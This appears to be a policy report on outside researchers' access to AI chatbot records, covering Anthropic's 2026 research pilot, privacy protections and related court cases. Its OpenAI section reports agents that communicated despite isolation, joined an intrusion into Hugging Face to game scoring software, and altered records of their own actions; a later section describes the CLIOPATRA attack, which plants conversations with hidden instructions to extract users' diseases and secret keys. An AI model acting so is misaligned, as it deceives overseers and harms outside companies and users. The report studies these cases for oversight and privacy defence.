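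The claim is much too optimistic for conversations. A label can mark a field as the user's message, but it doesn't show that the message describes her mother's illness or that she never agreed to let a university read it. Somebody has to settle the question of consent, remove the identifying details and decide which applicants to trust. Some business customers also choose an option under which the company keeps none of their data, so it has no records of their conversations to share.

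The study of reliance, for example, needs about 184,000 replies from the two versions combined. A person who spent 30 seconds checking each reply for identifying details would need more than 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. Software could do most of the checking, but someone would still have to measure how much it missed, and then do the same for other languages.

Vetting has already proved difficult in simpler programmes. Longpre and colleagues report that some applicants for researcher access to AI models suspected it helped to know an employee, and that applicants sometimes heard nothing back, possibly in part because companies had assigned few staff to a backlog of applications. These applicants wanted only to test a model. People who want to read users' conversations would need closer vetting, and a company that is not required to hire staff for this could leave them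 waiting for years.

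## What happened when companies let outside researchers in?

In 2026 two AI companies gave outsiders some access to their records. Anthropic let three research teams use its users' conversations to study their own questions, although the teams never saw the conversations. OpenAI let investigators read the raw records of AI agents that had broken into another company's systems. The outsiders learned things they could not have learned otherwise, but the companies decided who got access and what they could publish from the records. Social media researchers have worked on similar terms for much longer, and companies have since withdrawn some of their access.

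### How Anthropic's pilot worked

The pilot began in February 2026 with Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose them because they had expertise its own staff lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with the minor problems of a trial.

Each team wrote a set of questions for Claude to answer about every conversation in a sample, using Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's staff helped phrase the questions so the tool could run them. The teams then tested the questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations, and could revise the questions one last time. After a review by its legal and privacy staff, Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 real conversations per team from April and May 2026.

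All the conversations came from consumer accounts. The Stanford and Oxford teams studied the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, the programming tool. METR's sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic left out business accounts and API traffic, so none of the teams could study products that other firms build on Claude.

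The raw text stayed on Anthropic's servers. The researchers received counts, along with titles and descriptions of groups of similar conversations, and had about 60 days to analyse them and share a draft. The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that might help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The teams were otherwise free to publish findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its tool.

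Before it handed over the results, Anthropic's staff read the description of every group and altered or removed a few:

| Team | Groups altered or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33%, not counting one question that Anthropic dropped entirely | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

According to Anthropic, it shared most of the evidence of misuse and held back only descriptions of how people got around its safeguards. It told the teams which groups it had changed and why. The Stanford team reports instead in its paper that Anthropic removed the conversations that did not comply with its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total. Anyone who wants to study misuse with these data needs to know which account is right, because much of the misuse may be missing if it is Stanford's.

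The few per cent of Stanford's results that Anthropic altered or removed is also large compared with the rate of rare harms. In Anthropic's own study of disempowerment, severe distortion of reality occurred in 0.076% of conversations, and the altered or removed share was more than 50 times that. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used the redactions to hide such cases, but the small percentages do not rule it out.

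### What the Stanford team found

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May. They asked what work people bring to Claude, how much control they keep, and where the work goes wrong.

Claude rated each task by how hard it would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage an error could do. Of the tasks it could rate, 20% were ephemeral (private and easily reversed), 24% were operational (moderate stakes inside a team), 44% were consequential (affecting outsiders or hard to undo) and 12% were high-stakes. Legal and financial guidance had the highest average rating, and about 24% of those conversations were high-stakes.

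Anthropic mistakenly announced that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks. The figure behind that claim, 56%, excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. The paper's abstract contains a similar error, giving 67% as the share of conversations in which Claude actively teaches. That figure covers only the 70% of conversations in which the user was trying to learn something, so the overall share is about 47%.

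The scale also works better for office work than for private dangers. Health and lifestyle guidance averaged 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.14 for legal and financial guidance. Many of the health and lifestyle conversations were presumably about recipes or exercise. But a task counts as ephemeral partly because it is private and affects only the user, which is also true of a question about stopping a medicine. Claude may have rated such questions correctly, since safety is also part of the scale, but the average doesn't show whether it did.

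The person led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. Claude did the task with little or no human input in 18.2%. It did so in 58.7% of conversations about making presentation slides and 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance.

People significantly reworked Claude's output in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks but only 52% of those about high-stakes tasks, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. In their results, Shao and colleagues suggest that people examine the output most closely when the stakes are highest, but in their conclusion they worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. Either could be true, because someone who asks Claude to explain a clause in a contract may be checking the clause or may be about to sign without checking Claude's answer. Reading a few dozen of the conversations would probably settle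 the question, but the pilot's rules did not allow anyone to read them.

Something slowed the user down in 49.7% of conversations. Claude was the source of the problem in 38.6% of these and the user in 19.4%. In the other 42.0%, the two made things worse together, typically when the user gave a vague request and Claude misread it. Invented facts were the source in 8.3% of the conversations with a problem, or about 4% of all conversations. This is one of the few numbers from the pilot that resembles a rate of faults, but it covers only the inventions that slowed the user down. A user who believes an invented fact may have a smooth conversation, but is in more danger than one who notices it.

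Users took active steps to fix the problem in 78.7% of these conversations. Challenging Claude's reasoning worked especially well, with outcomes rated productive in 81.5% of cases. But the ratings came from Claude, so a conversation in which it talked a user out of a correct objection might count as a success.

### How well the Stanford team checked its labels

All these figures depend on Claude's labels, which Shao and colleagues had little opportunity to test. For each question, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. At first the labels matched 56% of the time. The team then reworded the questions until the labels matched on all of the same conversations.

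The final score is weak evidence, because the researchers had adjusted the questions to fit those particular conversations. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would not prove much, because if Claude labelled 74% of conversations correctly, it would have about a 5% chance of getting all ten right (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

They also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations, to check that the labels did not all pile up in one category. They measured this with normalised entropy:

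H_norm = H / log K

Here K is the number of categories and H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the labels are spread. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if every label is equally common. Several of the main questions scored between 0.75 and 0.80. These scores show that the conversations were spread across different categories, but not that they were labelled correctly, since a program that chose labels at random would score almost 1.

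Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the labels on Claude's own data. They expect that "a small number" of conversations are in the wrong category, but their tests do not establish that the number is small. The large differences, such as the one between slides and medical guidance, would probably remain even if a fair number of conversations were mislabeled. I would trust a difference of a few percentage points much less.

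The comparison of countries is weaker still. Across 19 countries, people in those that scored higher on government AI readiness were more likely to seek understanding (r = 0.54, p = 0.018) and less likely to use Claude's output directly (r = −0.46, p = 0.049). The team tested three such correlations, and a standard correction for that many tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The result on understanding would narrowly miss that threshold, and the result on direct use would miss it by a wide margin. These results justify studying more countries, but they hardly support the paper's suggestion that AI may deepen inequalities between places.

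### Early results from Oxford and METR

In early December 2026 Anthropic still listed the other two papers as unfinished, so only early results are public.

The Oxford team studied how people feel while they use Claude. When Claude was warm, people tended to be more positive, and when it refused or disagreed, they tended to push back. People also tended to be more intellectually engaged when Claude behaved eccentrically. Absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related in much the same way as in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

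These patterns do not show who influenced whom, since a friendly user may also bring out a warmer Claude. Claude also judged both the person's feelings and its own behaviour from the same text. If a conversation reads as cheerful, Claude may rate both highly, and the two will appear connected even if the person was miserable. The team would need to ask some users how they felt, which the pilot did not allow.

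METR wanted to know how much time coding agents save and whether newer models save more. Anthropic chose a period that included the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare use before and after. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared the estimates with the time the tasks actually took. The early results suggest that newer models save significantly more time.

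METR also compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. That is encouraging, but a correlation does not detect a consistent error. If Claude's estimates were always double the true time, the correlation would be perfect and the apparent speed-up would be double the real one. Such an error would distort the comparison between the two models less, because it would affect both equally.

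METR had already tried a similar method on its own employees. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a METR researcher used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven technical staff to estimate that the tool made tasks between about 1.5 and 13 times faster. The researcher regarded this as a soft upper bound and believed that the true productivity gain was substantially lower. The researcher could also go back to a strange transcript or ask a colleague about it, neither of which METR could do in Anthropic's pilot.

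None of the three teams set out to measure how often Claude harms people, so the pilot shows that outsiders can study their own questions but not yet that they can fill the gap in research on harm. The teams could not have run the study of heavy users' emotional reliance described earlier, because they had no way to follow a person over time. Rare harms would also be hard to study. For example, with a minimum group size of 50, a pattern rarer than one in 5,000 could not form its own group in a sample of 250,000. The company plans to raise its minimum substantially to protect privacy, which would hide more of these patterns.

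### Questions that went wrong

Unlike Anthropic's own researchers, the outside teams couldn't keep rewording their questions, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review each time it showed them new results. They had to get the questions right on WildChat first.

Some questions that worked well on WildChat later produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's larger share of casual and creative use. For example, if none of the ten WildChat conversations in the Stanford team's checks involves a contract, nobody has tested how the question about high-stakes work handles contracts.

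In Oxford's case, Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had led the tool to produce misleading descriptions. This may well have been the right decision, since Claude tends to find a fault in every conversation if a question forces it to look for one. But the results were about Anthropic's own product, and the Oxford team could not read the conversations to see whether it agreed that the descriptions were misleading. Anthropic does not give the wording of the question in its account of the pilot, so other researchers can't judge the decision either.

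It would be better to test questions on a few thousand Claude conversations whose users had agreed to let researchers read them. Even though they would come from volunteers, these conversations would probably be closer to ordinary Claude use than chats from 2023 and 2024 with other companies' models. Anthropic says it is looking for ways to help outsiders develop their questions in advance, but has not announced a method.

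The safeguards were also laborious. Anthropic found that the pilot was slow by its own standards and took a lot of staff time, and it names both as obstacles to a larger programme. This is further evidence that companies can't open user conversations to outsiders with minimal effort.

### How independent were the researchers?

*Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a blog post by the compliance firm Captain Compliance, concludes that the researchers controlled the questions and the interpretation while Anthropic controlled the data and the tool. That seems fair. Anthropic chose the partners, drew the samples, ran the analysis and paid for it, and its Societal Impacts team had the final say on what to share. A grant from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI supported the Stanford team's work.

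The choice of partners matters more than the payment for computing, which is probably the least of these concerns. A team that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and a harsh critic who had never worked with Anthropic would have been unlikely to get into the first round. The teams also had to trust that the samples were random and complete. There is no sign that they were not, but a team that saw only totals would not notice missing conversations.

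Anthropic made the work easier to check by describing the contract terms, reporting how much it had redacted, and publishing the exact results each team received. Other researchers can now reanalyse those results and compare the Stanford paper with the data behind it. They still cannot check the earlier step, in which Claude turned conversations into labels.

The promise that the teams could publish inconvenient findings has not been seriously tested. Stanford's main results, that people stay in charge and that difficulties are often productive, are comfortable for Anthropic. If a team had found that Claude regularly talked people out of seeing a doctor, Anthropic would have had no right to block the finding for being embarrassing, but it could have questioned the finding's accuracy or claimed that some details were confidential. Nobody knows how broadly it would have used those rights.

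Anthropic is not obliged to repeat the exercise. It has invited interested researchers to fill in a form and says it is still working out whether it can expand the programme.

### The review of the Hugging Face records

OpenAI opened its records because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the website where programmers share models, during a test of hacking ability in July 2026. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

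OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit. The investigators then asked how the company had put together the data, and it invited them back. In their second report, they pointed out that the records were incomplete, so OpenAI invited them a third time and gave them a fuller set. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their written reasoning.

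The extra visits improved the findings. The investigators first thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had given them only the first set of records and two days, they might have published the mistake.

Unlike Anthropic's partners, these investigators could read raw text. OpenAI could allow this more easily because the records came from software taking a test, so there were few if any customers' secrets to protect. But OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. METR's private report included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, except where noted in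 the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR was not paid, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

The records showed that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by accident and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, not to steal the answers. The transcripts also include agents' reasons for joining even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Hugging Face could have traced the intrusion in its own logs, but it had no access to this reasoning.

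The agents looked for ways to change the record of their own actions, and they succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. All the changes the investigators saw were small. Still, an auditor who relies on records of a capable agent's actions would need a copy the agent cannot alter.

METR also does not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. A small part of the agents' communication was missing from the data, and the investigators had so much text to analyze that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI excluded some subjects from the review, including earlier incidents during training, a later breach of its own infrastructure and its plans to prevent a repetition. The review therefore explains what the agents did much better than what in their training led them to do it.

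METR wants future investigators to go further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It thinks they should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, and it accepts that this could take weeks or months.

The report is unusually open about the pressure on its authors. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. METR was also one of Anthropic's three partners at the time. If companies invite only a few organisations they trust, those organisations have a lot to lose by offending any of the companies.

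A commenter on the version posted to the online forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American air crashes, and to control what they publish. Investigators with such access would not need to stay on good terms with the company. However, METR was at work within three weeks of the attack, while OpenAI was still investigating, and a new public body might not have been ready so quickly.

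### What social media researchers have lost

Researchers who study social media have relied on companies' goodwill for access for much longer. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) described its experience to the British communications regulator in *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* (2025), saying that platforms often share only part of their data or withdraw a tool with little notice.

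The best-known example is CrowdTangle, Meta's popular tool for analysing posts on its platforms. Meta closed it and replaced it with the Meta Content Library, which researchers reach through an archive at the University of Michigan. Critics have complained about the quality of the library's data and how long applications take. An intermediary such as Michigan may well decide more fairly who gets access, but it can only offer the data that the company supplies.

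A company can also end access by raising the price. Twitter, now X, used to give university researchers free or heavily discounted data. By the time the research centre CSMaP gave its evidence, the cheapest package cost $42,000 a month, or about half a million dollars a year, for 50 million posts. CSMaP says this affected hundreds of projects. It is not neutral, since it depends on such data and wants governments to make companies share it, but there is little doubt about the closure or the price increase.

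The centre also asks for audits to confirm that researchers receive accurate and complete data. The two AI exercises suggest that summaries would be harder to check than raw records. METR noticed gaps because it could examine individual messages and transcripts and ask for more. The Stanford team received groups and percentages, which would have looked much the same if some conversations had been missing.

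Losing access would probably damage AI research more than it has damaged social media research. When a platform closes its tool, researchers can still try to copy public posts from its website, though this carries legal risks. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so AI researchers would have to go back to donated histories and old public collections. They could keep using the published results of Anthropic's pilot even if the company never ran another. But to find out whether people had come to rely on Claude more since May 2026, they would need a new sample, which only Anthropic could provide.

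## Can usage records be shared without exposing people?

Users' privacy is the strongest reason a company can give for refusing to share their conversations. Counts and short summaries are much safer to release than full conversations, but researchers have shown that summaries can also reveal private information. The most reliable protection, differential privacy, works well for studying common behaviour but badly for studying rare harms or following the same people over time.

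### Why removing names isn't enough

Software can easily delete names and birth dates from a table of patients because they are in known columns. Removing identifying information from a chat is harder because it has no columns, and details such as a town or a child's illness can identify the writer even without her name, as in the earlier example of the divorce.

Language models told to remove personal details often leave some in. For *CLIOPATRA*, researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google built a local copy of Anthropic Insights and gave it 100 invented medical conversations. They told a small Claude model to summarise each one without personally identifiable information. The summaries still revealed the person's gender in 53% of cases, the disease in 49% and the age in 22%. The model may have roughly followed Anthropic's instructions, which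 mention names, locations and phone numbers but not age or illness. Any list of forbidden details is likely to be incomplete.

### Four kinds of protection

| Protection | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction: software deletes names, addresses and similar details | A search for someone's name or phone number | The story identifies the person | The deleted details may be the ones that explain the harm |
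| Minimum group size: the company publishes nothing about groups below a cut-off | A published group that describes only a few people | Subtraction can reveal a hidden number, and fake conversations can fill up a group | Rare harms disappear |
| Secure room: analysts work on monitored machines and cannot take data out | Copying and large leaks | An analyst may recognise someone, or an approved result may give someone away | Staff must vet the analysts and check every result |
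| Differential privacy: software adds random noise to the results | Results that depend heavily on one record | Someone with many records may have weaker protection | Noise drowns small counts |

A secure room would let researchers compare an AI model's labels with the conversations, which Anthropic's outside partners could not do. It would stop them from taking the text away, but an analyst could still recognise a neighbour and learn something private about her. Secure rooms therefore suit a few vetted people who need to check several hundred conversations, and the results still need another form of protection before anyone publishes them.

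Readers can sometimes use subtraction to get around a minimum group size. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which the published results list 70% as low frustration and 29% as medium. The company hides the "high" category because it is too small, but readers can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation, which seems reasonable for frustration. The disclosure would be more serious if the category were suicidal intent and the group's description were narrow enough for someone to recognise its members. Rounding to the nearest 10% would give 70% and 30%, which would hide the last conversation.

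Comparing two published counts can also expose a person. Suppose a company reports 4,213 users in crisis one day and 4,212 after Maria closes her account, and nothing else has changed. Anyone who knows when she left can work out that she was one of the users in crisis.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy prevents this by making every possible result almost as likely without any one record as with it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition:

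Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are two sets of records that differ by one record, M is the method (including its random noise) that produces the result, and E is any set of possible results. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails, and it is zero in the examples below.

If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with Maria's record as without it. If someone thought there was a 10% chance that her record was in the data, seeing the result could raise their estimate to at most about 15%.

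The usual way to protect a count is to add Laplace noise, a random number that is most often close to zero. If one person can contribute at most k records, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × k / ε. With ε at 0.5:

| Most records one person can contribute | Standard deviation of the noise | As a share of a count of 10,000 | As a share of a count of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.03% | 28% |
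| 5 | 14 | 0.14% | 141% |
| 100 | 283 | 2.8% | 2,828% |

With one record per person, the noise hardly affects a count of 10,000 but could easily turn a count of 10 into 6 or 14. If one person may contribute 100 conversations, a count of 10 becomes useless. The company could reduce the noise by keeping only five conversations from each person, but it would lose most of what the heaviest users wrote, which is what a researcher studying emotional reliance needs most.

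Counting people instead of conversations only partly helps. Suppose a researcher checks the same users for signs of reliance every month for a year. Each person adds at most one to each monthly count but can affect all 12. To keep the total ε at 0.5, the company has to divide it among the months, which raises the standard deviation of the noise in each count from 2.8 to about 34. That much noise is still small for a group of 10,000 users, but it would hide a severe problem that affected 30 of them.

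Studies that follow the same users over time are the hardest to protect, because each person contributes more data, so more noise has to be added. Anthropic's pilot avoided the problem by drawing a separate sample for each study. The company says it would reconsider its privacy analysis if it ran several studies on one sample or supported research that followed users over time.

### The audit of Anthropic's pilot

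Anthropic's pilot relied on redaction, minimum group sizes and staff review, not differential privacy. When Anthropic introduced the tool in 2024, its researchers said that formal privacy guarantees were hard to apply to such detailed written descriptions.

Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic wrote a threat model, a description of what an attacker might want and be able to do. Anthropic based the attacker on the UK data protection regulator's "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any public resource to identify someone. It also assumed that this person has the best AI models available and knows exactly how the tool works.

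The attacker could succeed in four ways: by linking a named person to their use of Claude, by learning a sensitive fact about someone identifiable, by exposing a small group such as a local congregation, or by connecting an organisation to something it has not made public. Narrowing the candidates to a short list can be enough to succeed, and Anthropic worries more if the list is of 20 people who want advice on ending a relationship than if it is of 20 people who like swimming.

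Anthropic gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the threat model and the groups it planned to publish. It gave the lab's testers $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to identify users or otherwise violate the threat model. According to Anthropic, they identified nobody. They linked one group to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the group's description repeated distinctive wording from the software, but they could not connect the project's use to any person or organisation. Anthropic plans to change how its tool writes descriptions, and to try the testers' linking method itself before future releases.

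This is good evidence that those particular summaries were hard to trace to individuals. It is weaker evidence about the system that produced them, because the testers worked from finished results that Anthropic's staff had already reviewed. Two weeks is also short compared with the years that published data can stay online, during which attackers' AI models will improve.

The threat model includes an attacker who plants fake conversations to expose someone else's, but the attack is considered impractical. Anthropic announces a study's dates only afterwards, so the attacker wouldn't know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The fake conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling and pass reviews by software and staff.

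### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* tested this attack on its local copy, with the aim of discovering a target's disease. The test data mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from WildChat. The attack added fake conversations designed to end up in the same group as the target's, with hidden instructions for the model that writes the group's description.

In the first test, the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and the tool analysed about 1,000 conversations. With Claude models running the tool, the best version of the attack found the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known facts alone. A more cautious version, which answered only when it found clear evidence, gave an answer in 17% of cases and was right every time.

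Larger samples made the attack much harder. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version of the attack gave an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even in the largest sample, all its answers were correct.

These figures assume that the target's conversation is in the sample. If a company samples one conversation in 1,000, and the attack works 2% of the time when the target is in the sample, the chance of exposing a particular conversation is about 2 in 100,000. The attacker would also have to plant about 50,000 fake conversations to get 50 into the sample. So the danger to an ordinary user is probably very small, and Anthropic has a reasonable argument that the attack isn't worth the trouble.

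The researchers still think the Imperial audit was too narrow. They point out that if the tool is opened to outsiders, some people will know a study's design in advance, and that criminals already send AI services enormous numbers of automated messages. In their view, an audit is most useful when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most likely one. When they reported the attack to Anthropic, the company questioned how feasible it was, but acknowledged the general risk and described improvements it was considering.

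Their test of the tool's automatic privacy check is harder to dismiss. Anthropic Insights has a model score each group's description from 1 to 5 and removes those that score 1 or 2. The researchers applied the check to 163 descriptions that had revealed a target's disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score. The model's explanations cited the lack of names and the generic symptoms, but the attacker needed only the combination. Anthropic's staff also read every description in the pilot, but the researchers built another version of the attack whose results look like harmless requests.

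Part of the privacy risk comes from letting a model describe conversations in its own words. OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use instead sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. The researchers agree that this makes private details less likely to appear in the results, although planted conversations could still help a small category reach 100 users.

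### Summaries with a formal guarantee

Liu and colleagues, who work at Google, designed Urania to produce similar summaries with differential privacy. It works like this:

1. Software groups similar conversations, as Anthropic Insights does, but uses a differentially private method to find the centres of the groups.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops those that appear too small.
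3. A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, which may have about 200 entries.
4. Software counts the keywords in each group, adds noise and keeps the most common ones.
5. Another model writes the group's description from those keywords alone.

The last model never receives a conversation, so it can't repeat anyone's private story, even if someone has planted instructions in the data. The privacy guarantee depends on the added noise, not on a model following its privacy instructions.

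*CLIOPATRA* includes a test of the same attack on Urania. With Claude models and ε at 25, 48% of the cautious attack's answers were right, down from 100% against Anthropic's design. With ε at 50, the figure was 65%, and with Alibaba's Qwen models it was still 100%. The noise clearly hindered the attacker, but these are very weak privacy settings. An ε of 25 allows a result to be about 72 billion times as likely with someone's record as without it, so the formal guarantee means almost nothing. Peter Kairouz of Google worked on both the attack and Urania, so the comparison is not fully independent.

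The guarantee also applies per conversation, not per person. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that someone with several conversations can affect both the grouping and the later counts. A person who talks to a chatbot every night would therefore have weaker protection than someone who used it once.

The evidence on quality is mixed. *CLIOPATRA* reports that Liu and colleagues found Urania covered noticeably fewer topics than a system without formal protection, even at weak privacy settings. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that judges in the same evaluation preferred Urania's summaries. Both findings could be true, because a summary can read well and still leave out an unusual subject.

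That November 2026 study also applied Urania to real conversations in which people asked Google's Nano Banana to make or edit pictures. Viral trends and school projects suit the method because so many people's requests involve them. A rare but dangerous kind of medical advice would probably fall below the method's minimum group size, as it could in Anthropic Insights.

### Did the users agree?

Even perfect anonymity would not mean that people had agreed to take part. Many users don't know what companies already do with their chats. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five train on consumer conversations by default and reserve the right to have people read them, but only Gemini warns users about this in the chat interface. On at least two of them, clicking thumbs-up or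 thumbs-down can allow that conversation to be used for training even if the user has opted out. Christakis also cites a study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

Supporters of access can fairly reply that a count with random noise added intrudes much less than an employee reading the chat. But users who never understood how the company itself uses their records can hardly have consented to anyone else using them. Asking everyone to opt in would solve this, but self-selection would then distort the sample, as it does with donated histories. For summaries, a reasonable compromise would be a clear notice with a separate switch to opt out of research. Most people would probably leave the switch alone, so the sample would stay fairly complete. Researchers who want to read whole conversations should need explicit permission.

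Stronger privacy would sometimes make research on harm harder. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training on the conversations, strict limits on storage and as little human review as possible. This would benefit the people who use it, but most studies would lose the conversations in which a chatbot's mistakes could hurt someone most, unless the company could still count failures inside the sealed system.

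European data protection law covers personal data but not anonymous information, which is also a practical reason to make records truly anonymous. Anthropic's threat model takes three tests from European regulators' draft guidelines: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about an individual. Conversations with the names removed would often fail all three.

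### Secrets and promises to businesses

Conversations can also contain trade secrets. In another *CLIOPATRA* experiment, the attack recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 invented programming requests. A company whose employee pasted a real key into a conversation would have good reason to object to any release that might contain it.

Whether the law protects such secrets depends partly on the kind of account. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a case in which a woman claimed that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in its public chatbot. In January 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed her claim. He reasoned that she had not taken reasonable measures to protect the ideas, because she had voluntarily shared them with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. The ruling does not bind other courts and did not deal with business products with negotiated confidentiality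 terms.

A developer that promised a hospital or a bank not to share its data can't break that promise just because a researcher has a good question. But it could offer future customers a contract clause that allows research, or ask existing ones to volunteer. The airline in the earlier example might agree to share counts of wrong refunds if nobody outside saw its bookings. As with other voluntary requests, firms with something to hide would probably refuse.

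AI companies also have secrets, such as system prompts and details of unreleased models. Protecting these is a good reason to withhold particular fields from a trace, but not to withhold a count of dangerous answers.

### Twenty million conversations in court

A more troubling objection is that an archive collected for research could be used for surveillance. Police, opposing lawyers or hackers might want it for purposes its creators never intended. A copyright lawsuit has already shown how a large set of conversations can end up with people the users never expected to read them.

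The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), the publishers first asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. (Lee says this was 0.5% of the logs OpenAI had kept, but also puts the total in the tens of billions. These figures conflict, since 20 million is 0.5% of 4 billion.) In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position and proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work.

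OpenAI argued that whole conversations reveal far more than single answers. *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance* reports that the company compared this to hearing an entire private discussion instead of a five-second extract. The comparison is fair, but a narrower sample would also have helped OpenAI's defence.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. Wang had found that conversations could help show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers even if they contained none of the publishers' articles. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought three safeguards were enough: the sample's reduced size, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material. He also noted that users had given their conversations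 to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones are tapped.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly hiding datasets and logs (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI denied breaking an order to preserve evidence or misrepresenting what it could search. The sanctions could stop OpenAI from relying on the 20-million-chat sample (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early November, when the parties were also waiting for a decision on whether the case needs a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Stein's January decision therefore seems to be the latest ruling on whether OpenAI must hand over the conversations.

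The judge found that redaction and legal restrictions gave users adequate protection, which weakens the claim that no outsider could safely handle such records. The ruling gives researchers no right to the data, however, and the risk remains considerable at this scale. If the software missed identifying details in one of every 1,000 conversations, the sample would contain 20,000 that could expose someone.

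The case is also a warning to anyone planning a research archive, because a university that stored chats for a study of loneliness might receive a demand for them in an unrelated lawsuit. Chats may also lack the legal protection people expect. Mondaq describes a February 2026 decision that attorney-client privilege did not cover documents a criminal defendant had created with a public AI tool.

The best reply is a query system, which avoids making a second copy of the records. It works less well for studies over time, because a company that follows people for a year has to keep their records for a year. A fixed deletion date and a ban on other uses would reduce the danger, but a court could still order the company to preserve the records.

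### Leaks to advertising trackers

Some chat services already send parts of conversations to other companies for purposes other than research. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested the websites of 42 services in May 2026 by creating accounts, typing prepared questions and recording what each site sent out. Twenty-one services sent conversation titles to third-party trackers, which companies use for advertising and to analyse how people use a site. Nine sent the user's exact words.

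The tracker could often learn who was writing. Nineteen of the 21 services also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and on 15 of them the same company received both the address and part of the conversation. Some health chatbots passed on a message about anxiety and trouble sleeping, and some legal ones passed on questions about the user's immigration status.

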